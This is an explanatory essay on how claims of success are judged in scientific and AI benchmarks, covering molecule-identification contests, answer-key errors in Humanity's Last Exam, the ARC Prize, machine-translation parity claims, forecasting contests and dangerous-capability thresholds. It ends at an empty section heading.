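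Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Confronting spurious evaluations of computational methods in small molecule mass spectrometry* that a simple model could score well on existing benchmarks by predicting which candidate was the sort of molecule that chemists measure. As a remedy, they used another program to generate wrong candidates that look like molecules in spectral libraries. Liu and colleagues report that with such candidates, a model that ignores the spectra does little better than chance.

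In MassSpecGym's hardest task, a program has to propose the structure without a list of candidates. *One Small Step with Fingerprints, One Giant Leap* reported in 2025 that a two-part program got 31% of the structures right at the first attempt, a "tenfold improvement" on earlier methods. The developers took the first part, a trained model that translates the spectrum into a list of chemical features, from an earlier project. Liu and colleagues could not reproduce that model's performance from its published training recipe, and its output looked as though test data had leaked into the training. When they replaced it with a version they trained themselves, the success rate fell to 3.29%, barely above the 2.30% of the earlier program DiffMS.

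The score of a program called FRIGID also fell, from 18.29% to 9.05%, after its developers stopped training part of it on simulated spectra of molecules chosen for their resemblance to the test molecules. That was still the best score on the corrected list. Yu and colleagues report 23.9% for MS-GPT, a newer program that the audit did not cover. Most programs before 2026 scored below 3%, so progress on this task has been real and fast, but it began later than the published scores suggested.

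All these programs for proposing structures receive the correct formula, which a chemist may not have. Not having it lowered accuracy in another version of the list task, where the candidates share only the mass of the unknown. MIST ranked the true molecule first in 53% of cases with the correct formula and in 32% with a predicted one.

### No agreed meaning of "solved"

CASP's organisers could call a prediction competitive with experiment because both produce a set of coordinates. The scale for identifying molecules doesn't allow that comparison, because even if a program ranked the true molecule first in every challenge, a chemist would still need a reference standard to confirm each new identification. "Solved" could only mean that programs are right often enough for most purposes without confirmation, and the field hasn't agreed on how often that is. In forensic toxicology, where the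 result may end up in court, the rules require comparison with a standard however accurate the program is.

The highest achievable score is also unknown. Suppose that in 30% of challenges, two isomers fit the spectrum equally well. A perfect program could only guess between them, so its expected score from the spectra alone would be 70% + 15% = 85%. The real proportion could be much higher or lower. In 2016, nobody ranked abietic acid first, although its spectrum was informative. Yu and colleagues report that this may be partly because it is very similar to another molecule, isopimaric acid. They also cite a later study of the same data in which four programs all ranked the correct molecule below 20th for the same 15 compounds, mostly because the spectra contained few fragments.

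The programs of 2016 had probably not reached the ceiling. A combination of six programs ranked 82 molecules first, while the best single entry in the contest ranked 70 first. If each program had extracted everything the spectra contained, combining them would not have helped. To estimate the ceiling, researchers would have to measure the likely isomers of each target and see how many they could tell apart. The American government laboratory PNNL (2026) describes a related approach, in which researchers calculated how the chance of identifying a molecule depends on the precision of the measurements.

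Even without a ceiling, the organisers could have tracked improvement, as CASP did with its trend lines, if they had not changed the kind of data, the candidate lists, the choice of molecules and the scoring. They often had good reasons for these changes, which made the 2022 round closer to a chemist's real work than the 2016 round but also made the two rounds' scores impossible to compare. Running one unchanged program on the data from every round would show how much of the difference in scores came from the challenges themselves.

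## AI benchmarks: errors in the answer key and claims of saturation

CASMI's scores are hard to compare over time because its organisers kept changing the task. AI researchers mostly keep the task the same. They test language models, the programs behind chatbots, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key that they may reuse for years. This makes it easy to compare this year's model with last year's. But leaked answers can help every later model, and a wrong answer in the key counts against every model that gets the question right. In CASP, a faulty reference structure like the one for T1029 affects only one target in one round.

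### Leaked answers

Participants in a blind contest can't see the reference data. In *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) call this an essential part of rigour. Many benchmarks lack this protection because their makers publish the questions and answers. Developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, which may include the answer key or a discussion of it. A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. Even a developer who removes every copy of the answers can keep adjusting a model until it does well on that style of question.

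One way to look for the effect of leaks is to compare a model's results on material from before and after its training cutoff. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, using questions about 4,760 scientific advances. When four models chose which technical approach would lead to an advance, they did 3 to 6 percentage points worse on advances that came after their cutoffs. This drop is small compared with the one in CASMI 2016, where Dührkop's program lost about half its first places when retrained without the challenge molecules. However, training on a paper probably helps a model less than training on the exact question and its answer.

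The targets of a blind contest become an ordinary benchmark once their structures are public. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) gave CASP's 2024 targets to 12 general-purpose coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. The agents could not use other neural networks. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without it. The second score is far below the 50 or so that usually indicates a correct fold, so the model had evidently not memorised the published structures wholesale. With the databases, agents scored nearly as high as AlphaFold3 on targets with close templates, but less than half as high on targets for which a search found no template.

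### Counting saturated benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks, most of them from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are that close but not near the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and it may start to separate models again when better methods arrive. CASP's contact predictions stagnated in this sense for about 14 years.

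To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best model on a benchmark with the fifth best. They first estimate the standard error of each score s, written as a fraction, on a test with n questions:

SE(s) = √[s(1 − s) / √n]

They combine the two standard errors into one for the gap between the models, and then calculate

Saturation index = exp[−(gap / standard error of the gap)²]

The index is 1 if the two models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

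That count depends heavily on the √n in the first formula, because the usual formula for a standard error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want size to dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 94% on 1,000 questions and the fifth best scores 91%. Their formula gives an index of 0.81, which is high saturation. The usual formula gives 0.001, which is very low, and an ordinary statistical test would find a significant difference between the two models. When they tried the usual formula on the real data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. Their study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

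The index also leaves out the second condition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model always counts as having reached it. Five models stuck at 20% can get the same index as five models at 97%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a cluster of low scores does not mean the task is solved. CASP's organisers based their argument on experimental error, which would set a ceiling that does not depend on the current models, but they too ended up estimating the ceiling from past scores.

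#### What delays saturation

Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those less than two years old. This difference could be due to chance, but age was still one of the two most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together. The other was the number of questions, with larger tests less saturated. This result follows partly from the formula, which gives a larger test a lower index for the same gap between two models. Larger tests are still better in practice because they can detect smaller differences.

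Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as those with a fixed set of options. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated, but they were also newer, which could explain the difference. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of similar age.

The most surprising finding, that keeping the test questions private did not help prevent saturation, rests on only four private benchmarks out of 60. If two of those four had saturated, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Keeping questions private also helps ensure that a high score reflects ability instead of memory, which matters whether or not the leading models have similar scores.

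### Humanity's Last Exam

In January 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released a benchmark that they hoped would not saturate quickly. Leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes the new benchmark as 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. Each question is multiple-choice or has an answer short enough to check automatically.

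The paper's abstract called the test "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version that *Nature* published a year later, described it as "expert-level" instead of "final". Scale AI explains that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on questions with known answers, but not, by itself, an ability to do research.

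Different organisations report scores under different conditions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) and the testing company Artificial Analysis leave out questions with images. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* collects developers' reported results for systems that use tools such as web search. Anthropic also allowed tools for the score it reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

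| Date | System | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Best model in the makers' paper | All questions | 8% |
| April 2025 | Best model on Scale AI's list | Text only | 18.6% |
| December 2025 to April 2026 | Seven systems on Zoom's list | With tools | 52.1% to 54.7% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2,158 text-only questions | 55.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | With tools | 74.2% |

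The seven systems on Zoom's list show that stagnation can look like saturation. They came from five developers over four months, and their scores were within 2.6 points of each other. If they had been the only entries on a leaderboard, Akhtar and colleagues' index would have been 0.97, well inside the "very high" band. But seven months after the last of them, Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost 20 points higher than any of the seven.

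### How wrong answers lower the ceiling

If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect solver will score about 95%, because its correct answers to those questions won't match the key. Suppose a model scores 94% on 1,000 questions. The usual standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000), or 0.75 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.5 points. The model's score on a much larger set of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 92.5% to 95.5%. That range includes 95%, so the test can't distinguish this model from a perfect solver.

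In practice, the makers rarely know the exact error rate. An auditor might check 100 random questions and find five wrong answers. The true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, which puts the ceiling between 89% and 98%. A model at 94% might have reached the ceiling or be up to four points short of it. To narrow this range, somebody has to check more answers; adding unchecked questions doesn't help.

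Wrong answers in the key also distort scores well below the ceiling. A model that can answer 80% of questions correctly will score about 76% if 5% of the key is wrong. Scores above the ceiling are suspicious, because a model can agree with a wrong answer only by luck, by making the same mistake as the question's author or by having learned the key. If a model scored 99% on a test with a key known to be 5% wrong, its developer should check whether the key leaked into the training data.

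#### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam was especially likely to have errors in its answer key because of how its makers chose the questions. They tested each submission on the leading models of the time and rejected it if the models' answers matched the key. A question with a wrong answer in the key usually survives this filter, since a model's correct answer won't match the key.

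Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the models can solve 80% of all the questions. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions but almost none of the 50 faulty ones, so the share with wrong answers rises from 5% to about 21% (50 of 240). Expert reviewers can remove some of these, but they have to check answers that few people are qualified to judge.

#### Audits of the key

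Scale AI, one of the makers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), ran a public bug bounty that rewarded people for reporting serious errors and ended in March 2025, but many errors remained. *HLE-Verified*, an audit from February 2026, sorted the 2,500 questions into 668 that passed unchanged, 1,143 that the auditors revised and 689 that they could not settle. A revision doesn't always mean that the answer was wrong, because the audit also counts faults in a question's wording and worked solution.

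After the revisions, models scored 7 to 10 points higher overall, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the auditors had found a faulty question or answer. If the whole increase came from those items, they would make up about a quarter of the test.

A later check of physics questions found a lower but still substantial error rate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question about metal fatigue depends on the maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer is based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it is marked wrong however good its reasoning is.

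If the 99 questions were a random sample, the error rate for such questions would be between 10% and 25%. Physics may not be typical of the whole exam. But if 16% of all the answers in the key were wrong, a perfect solver would score 84%, and Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% would mean it had answered about 88% of the sound questions correctly. It would then be about 10 points short of the highest achievable score, instead of about 26.

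The way auditors look for errors also affects which ones they find. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes an efficient method, used on several statistics exams, of rechecking every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. This turned up two errors in the answer key for a 28-question high-school exam, including one where the key listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The method can't find a wrong answer that several models share with the key, so corrections tend to raise scores, as they did in CASP14.

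### HLE-Diamond

The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 272 include an image. Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam as a legacy test.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 68% on HLE-Diamond, with a margin of error of about three points, so the model was well below any plausible ceiling. The score is weak evidence of progress since the original exam, because the questions are different and, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models take HLE-Diamond without tools. Running the same model on both sets under the same conditions would show how much of any change comes from the questions.

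A smaller set of questions with a more accurate key is probably better. Cutting the set from 2,500 questions to 1,000 raises the margin of error at a score of 90% from 1.2 to 1.9 points, but if refinement cut the share of wrong answers in the key from 16% to 3%, the ceiling would rise by 13 points. The makers would still have to measure the remaining error rate before anyone could claim that a model had reached the new ceiling. Artificial Analysis also uses a language model to decide whether each answer matches the key, which adds another source of error.

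Stricter scoring can also get more information from a nearly saturated test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple prompts in families of four, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across a whole family. Much of that fall is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score may be more useful to someone who relies on a model all day.

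### The ARC Prize

Unlike the two exams, the ARC Prize had a set score at which its organisers would declare success. It uses a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to be easy for people and to require little knowledge, so that a program could not solve them through memory alone.

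In June 2024, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered a grand prize to the first team whose program solved 85% of a hidden set of puzzles. As in the RNA contest, Kaggle ran the submitted programs offline, here with limited computing power. Success required staying within that limit, because otherwise a program could try an enormous number of candidate rules for each puzzle until one fitted, which would show little about its ability to reason. The best score that year rose from 33% to 55.5%, and nobody won the grand prize.

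Commercial models can't run offline on Kaggle, so the organisers kept a separate leaderboard for them, with its own hidden set of 100 puzzles and a spending limit of $10,000. In December 2024, they tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model. It scored 75.7% within the limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The second score was above the 85% mark, but the run went far over the spending limit.

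The organisers did not award the prize or declare the problem solved. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough, but wrote that passing the test did not show human-level general intelligence and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He also thought the test was close to saturation, partly because a combination of many of the cheap Kaggle programs would have scored 81%. This was a reasonable reading, and it is hard to accuse the organisers of changing the standard afterwards, because they had published the cost limit before they saw the result. On 100 puzzles, a score of 87.5% also has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so the model's true success rate could have been below 85%.

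The result also came from a system that was never available to the public. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, run at its medium setting, scored 53% on the same kind of puzzles.

In March 2025 the organisers replaced the test with ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in which at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The released o3 scored about 3% on it. The organisers kept the 85% threshold and a cost limit for that year's contest, where the best program reached 24%. Commercial models improved much faster, and for the second time a model came close to the threshold but exceeded the cost limit. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026, at many times the allowed cost per puzzle.

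The third version, ARC-AGI-3, was released in March 2026. It uses small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the goal by trying things out. The leading models scored below 1% at launch. That figure predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6, so it doesn't show how current models perform.

### Features borrowed from blind contests

The ARC Prize is more like the blind contests than Humanity's Last Exam is. Its scored puzzles are hidden, and its main contest runs frozen programs that can't send the puzzles back to their developers. The leaderboard for commercial models is less secure, because testing a model over the internet means sending the puzzles to the company that runs it. The organisers set the threshold for success in advance, whereas CASP announced success in 2020 without having done so. Unlike CASP, they don't bring in independent assessors, but a puzzle with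 an exact answer leaves much less to judge than a protein structure does.

Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions for checking whether models are overfitted to the public ones. A large gap between a model's scores on the two sets would suggest a leak. But the published scores mostly come from the public questions, and the private set can't reveal wrong answers in the public key. Outside companies such as Artificial Analysis run some of the tests, which reduces the risk that developers report only favourable results.

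Both benchmarks use questions whose answers somebody already knows. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a blind contest by using laboratory experiments. An AI agent gets a description of a set of experiments, such as the same chemical reaction under ten different conditions, and has to rank them by their results. Sixteen tasks use unpublished experiments. The other 100 come from recent papers, so the researchers hid the source of each experiment, monitored the agents' web searches and stopped runs in which an agent came across the answer.

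The researchers also dealt with reference error before the test. For the public tasks, they avoided groups of experiments whose results were so close that measurement error might have decided the order. For the private tasks, the laboratories repeated their measurements. The best agent's average rank correlation on the public tasks was 0.478, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is what guessing would give. As in CASP's 2026 round, that low score may partly reflect how the tasks were chosen, because the researchers judged difficulty mainly by how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had done in a trial run. They did not use any model's scores to choose the private experiments.

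Unlike CASP, the project has no independent assessors, since the same team built the tasks and scored the agents. Its private experiments will also become less useful as a blind test if the team reuses them on models whose developers have already seen the tasks. But its repeated measurements could let researchers estimate the highest correlation that any agent could expect to reach, which the two puzzle and exam benchmarks don't allow. Researchers could make this estimate by checking how well the ranking from one repeat predicts the ranking from another.

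## AI against people: translation and forecasting contests

Some tasks, such as translation and forecasting, have no answer key, because a sentence has many good translations and nobody knows today what will happen next month. Researchers often judge AI systems on such tasks by comparing them with people. Human performance then serves as the standard, as laboratory measurements do in CASP. It brings similar difficulties, because people differ in skill and a small study can easily miss a real difference.

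### Microsoft's claim of human parity

WMT, an annual meeting on machine translation, runs contests in which teams translate the same new texts. In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese news from the 2017 contest. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined human parity as having no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave the machine's translations and the scores they gave human ones.

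The researchers hired bilingual crowd workers to rate English translations of Chinese sentences one at a time, scoring how accurately each conveyed the meaning on a scale from 0 to 100. In the main comparison, each set of translations received at least 1,827 scores. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and human translations made from scratch averaged 68.5. The difference was not significant, so the system met the definition.

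Hassan and colleagues were careful. They planted bad translations to catch inattentive raters, repeated the test and released the data. But their main comparison pooled three rounds on the same sentences. In three more rounds, each with new sentences, the human translation came first, ahead of the same system by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. No single lead was statistically significant, so each round also counted as parity.

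The result depended even more on the choice of human translation. WMT's official translation averaged only 62.1, statistically tied with the program that won the 2017 contest, which averaged 62.3. By Microsoft's definition, that older program was also at parity with WMT's translators.

### New raters, whole articles and original Chinese

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with the human translation made from scratch. They used only articles originally written in Chinese, and showed the raters both isolated sentences and whole articles. The table gives the share of raters' preferences that went to the human translation, excluding ties.

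| What raters judged | Isolated sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with the Chinese text | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Quality of the English alone | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

Only the 46% figure was not significantly different from an even split. Some mistakes were visible in whole articles but not in single sentences. For example, the machine translated the name of one app three different ways in a six-sentence article, while the human translator used the same name throughout. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than its p-value suggests, because four raters judged the same 50 articles and their preferences were not fully independent. The results for the English text alone are much clearer.

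In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues noticed that half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in the test had originally been written in English. WMT's translators had put them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which could make it easier for a machine to translate.

Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual researchers rank translations of 49 articles, with the neighbouring sentences visible. The human translation was significantly better when the text was originally Chinese. When it was originally English, Microsoft's system was slightly better, but the difference was not significant. On the originally Chinese text, the professionals saw a gap between human and machine nearly three times as wide as the researchers did, and they agreed with one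 another more.

The researchers then reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored about five points higher than the machine translation, and the difference was significant when they analysed those sentences separately. This result damages the claim most because it didn't depend on new raters or a new way of showing the text.

Neither study found a mistake in Microsoft's calculations, and Läubli and colleagues reproduced the tie on accuracy for isolated sentences. Microsoft's claim was true as defined, but the test could not support the broader claim that the system translated news as well as professionals. Hassan and colleagues had warned that their result might not hold for other subjects or languages, but it did not hold even for the same news and language pair.

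### The annual contest since then

Claims of parity continued, and *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) revisited those from WMT's 2019 contest. WMT has since adopted most of the critics' recommendations. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), in 2025 it used texts originally written in the source language, supplied whole documents and hired professional annotators. Under these stricter conditions, the human translation finished in the top group for six of 15 language pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in ten.

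| From English into | Best AI score | Human score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 | 1st |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 | 1st |
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 | 9th to 11th |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 | 11th to 13th |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 | 2nd |

The Maasai result shows that parity with a human translation can mean little. The best system significantly outscored the human translation, but Kocmi and colleagues call the quality largely unusable, and the human translation also scored less than 10 out of 100. They add that WMT's translators are professionals, but their work is not necessarily checked as thoroughly as a sworn or published translation, and that annotators may prefer certain styles.

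The quality of the human translations varies a great deal. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the WMT campaigns from 2022 to 2024 in which experts marked individual errors. The human translation had at least one error in 19% to 87% of passages, depending on the language pair. In 2023 the human translation from Chinese into English, the direction of Microsoft's claim, came 12th out of 16. Kim and colleagues conclude that the human reference is no longer the best translation available, since a machine outscored it in all three campaigns of 2024. But in 2025 the human translation from Japanese into Chinese came first, up from second the year before, so a change of translator can matter as much as a year of progress in AI.

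For 2026, WMT entered two kinds of human translation, one made from scratch and the other by correcting a machine's output. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the human evaluation covered 48 systems and about 102,000 judgements. An automatic judge called FACET gave the corrected translations an average rank of 1.3 and the ones from scratch 13.3. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) cautions that FACET may favour text that stays close to the original's structure, so these ranks are not good evidence of which translations readers would prefer.

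Where AI outscores human translators on average, it still makes mistakes that a competent person would avoid. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples in 109 languages that leading systems struggle with. In one, two nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, so both are men, but three systems translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for women. Like CASP's 2026 targets, the examples were chosen for their difficulty, so failures on them do not show how good a typical translation is.

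### Professional forecasters against bots

Forecasting contests have an advantage over translation contests because their answers come from later events and so can't be leaked. But they have no natural score that marks success. Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are easy, so forecasters can only be compared with one another.

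The forecasting website Metaculus compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots, which are automated AI forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus's Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the summer round, which covered May to August. This was a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) reports a p-value of 0.00001 for the professionals' lead in the second quarter of 2025.

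The points come from the probabilities that each team gave to what actually happened. When two teams are compared, the professionals' lead on a question is

Lead = 100 × ln(professionals' probability / bots' probability)

If the professionals gave the outcome a 60% chance and the bots gave it 50%, the professionals lead by about 18 points. An average lead of 0.26 points is tiny, equivalent to a forecast of 50.13% against one of 50%.

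A few surprises can produce or hide an average lead that small. Suppose an event happens that the professionals gave a 10% chance and the bots gave 1%. The professionals gain 230 points on the bots for that question, which raises their average lead over 99 questions by 2.3 points.

### Why a tie does not show equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If they don't, the two teams may be equally good, or the test may have been too small to tell them apart.

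Suppose the 0.26-point gap had a standard error of 1.5 points, a figure invented for illustration. A gap would then have to exceed about 2.9 points to be significant, and the test would miss a true lead of 2 points nearly three times out of four. An organiser who wanted to announce parity could make a "tie" even more likely by asking fewer questions.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the teams differ by an amount that matters. The organiser first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest negligible difference, and the data then have to rule out a lead at least that large for either team. With a 5% risk of error on each side, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin:

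0.26 ± 1.645 × 1.5 = −2.2 to 2.7

The teams pass with a margin of 3 points and fail with a margin of 2. Failing means only that the data can't rule out a difference of more than 2 points. The next table keeps the gap at 0.26 and changes the number of questions.

| Number of questions | Invented standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Margin of 3 | Margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as many | 3.0 | −4.7 to 5.2 | No significant difference | Fails | Fails |
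| As in the example | 1.5 | −2.2 to 2.7 | No significant difference | Passes | Fails |
| Four times as many | 0.75 | −1.0 to 1.5 | No significant difference | Passes | Passes |

The real standard error may well be larger than 1.5. If the 20-point gap is the one that Wilson and Bash tested on 96 questions, their p-value implies a standard error of about 4.5 points. With that standard error, the interval for summer 2026 would run from about −7 to 8, and the teams would fail even with a margin of 5. The gap may vary less now, since two teams that make similar forecasts get similar scores. Still, the tie is much better evidence that the professionals have lost their 20-point lead than that the teams are equally good.

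Microsoft's definition of parity had the same weakness. Läubli and colleagues note in a footnote that "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence, but the definition requires only that no significant difference be found. Their own tie on isolated sentences does not show equivalence either. The human translation received 46% of the preferences, with a 90% interval from about 40% to 51%, so raters might have had no preference or might have favoured the machine by three to two.

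The Forecasting Research Institute's recent *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relies on similar reasoning. The institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. According to *The copier line* (2026), a critique of the benchmark's scores, the institute tested whether the leading AI entry, Cassi, differed from the superforecasters and got a one-sided p-value of 0.41. That gives no reason to think Cassi is better, but it doesn't establish that Cassi is as good. The institute also wrote, more carefully than in its headline, that the results fit parity better than a clear AI lead.

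### Who should choose the margin, and when

The organisers should publish the margin before anyone sees the results. Somebody who already knows that the interval runs from −2.2 to 2.7 can choose a margin of 3 to announce equivalence or a margin of 2 to deny it. Bot developers benefit from a wide margin and professional forecasters from a narrow one, so neither group should decide alone. The people who would act on the forecasts can better judge how much accuracy they could give up. A margin of 3 points is the difference between giving the outcome 51.5% and giving it 50%, which hardly matters to a newspaper reader but might matter to a fund that places thousands of bets.

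Organisers could also base the margin on how much people differ from each other. They could measure this by having two teams of ten professionals answer the same questions over several seasons, much as repeated crystal structures show how much experiments differ. If the teams' averages typically ended up 3 points apart, a margin of 2 points would require the bots to match professionals more closely than professionals match each other.

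The margin also determines how many questions the contest needs. With the variability implied by the 2025 figures, a margin of 2 points would require at least 1,300 questions, even if the measured gap were zero. Metaculus's professionals answer about 100 in a season. An organiser who works this out beforehand can run a longer contest, combine several seasons or admit that the contest cannot settle the issue.

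A company deciding whether to replace its forecasters with bots only needs to check that the bots aren't much worse. In the invented example, it would look only at the upper end of the interval and conclude that the professionals' advantage is probably below 2.7 points.

### Which people should count

Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and AI systems. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won before. This result is consistent with the tie with the professionals, because the Cup ranks individual entrants, while the professionals compete as a team, and combining forecasts usually cancels some individual mistakes.

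*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in an earlier Cup, in spring 2026, a Metaculus bot placed 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also placed 33rd among the 54 people who had answered most of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. The second comparison is a better guide to the bot's skill because the first includes many people who barely took part.

Alexander observed that in May 2026 the best single model on Metaculus's leaderboard was approaching the site's crowd forecast but remained far behind the professionals. Every model on that leaderboard gets the same fixed prompt, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026). The bots that tied with the professionals were instead a team of the ten best from a large field. If the organisers pick those ten by their scores on the same questions the professionals answer, the bot team also benefits from luck. Picking them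 by their scores on the remaining questions would avoid this.

ForecastBench has sometimes had the opposite imbalance. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that it compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. The objection is fair if the aim is to compare individual forecasters. But for an organisation that already pays for a crowd's forecasts, the crowd is the right benchmark, and a team of models would be the natural thing to test against it.

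On some questions, the toughest comparator is the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. ForecastBench shows forecasters this price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying it, and none demonstrably beat it. An AI system could therefore match the superforecasters on those questions by copying the price, which would be little evidence of its ability to forecast where no market exists.

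## Dangerous-capability tests: thresholds that must rule something out

AI companies also test their models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The company hopes to show that its model is not good enough to do this, whereas a contest organiser usually wants to know whether a system is good enough to succeed. If the company wrongly concludes that its model lacks a dangerous ability, people could get hurt.

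AI companies publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and set a capability threshold for each, the level at which they promise stronger safeguards. Evaluators can't let a model attempt the real harm, so they give it related tasks and decide what score would be worrying. A lower score supports the judgement that the model lacks the ability, while a higher one leads to safeguards or more testing. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported in its headline that Astra had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

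### The costs of each mistake

If CASP's organisers declare success too early, laboratories may rely on predicted structures with misplaced atoms, and funders may neglect work that is still needed, but researchers can discover the mistake later by measuring a structure. If a company wrongly decides that its model can't help make a weapon, an attack may be the first clear sign of the mistake.

The opposite mistake has costs too. Unnecessary safeguards delay releases and block legitimate questions from biologists. Suppose p is the chance that a model has the dangerous ability, H is the harm from wrongly clearing it, and C is the cost of safeguards it didn't need. If safeguards would prevent all the harm, clearing the model is the better choice only when

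p < C / (C + H)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the company should clear the model whenever p is below 50%. If the harm is 99 times the cost of the safeguards, p has to be below 1%. Nobody knows the real values, but the formula shows why "probably can't" may be good enough for a contest and far too weak for a safety decision. The company also has a conflict of interest, because it pays most of C while other people bear most of H.

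### When models reach the top score

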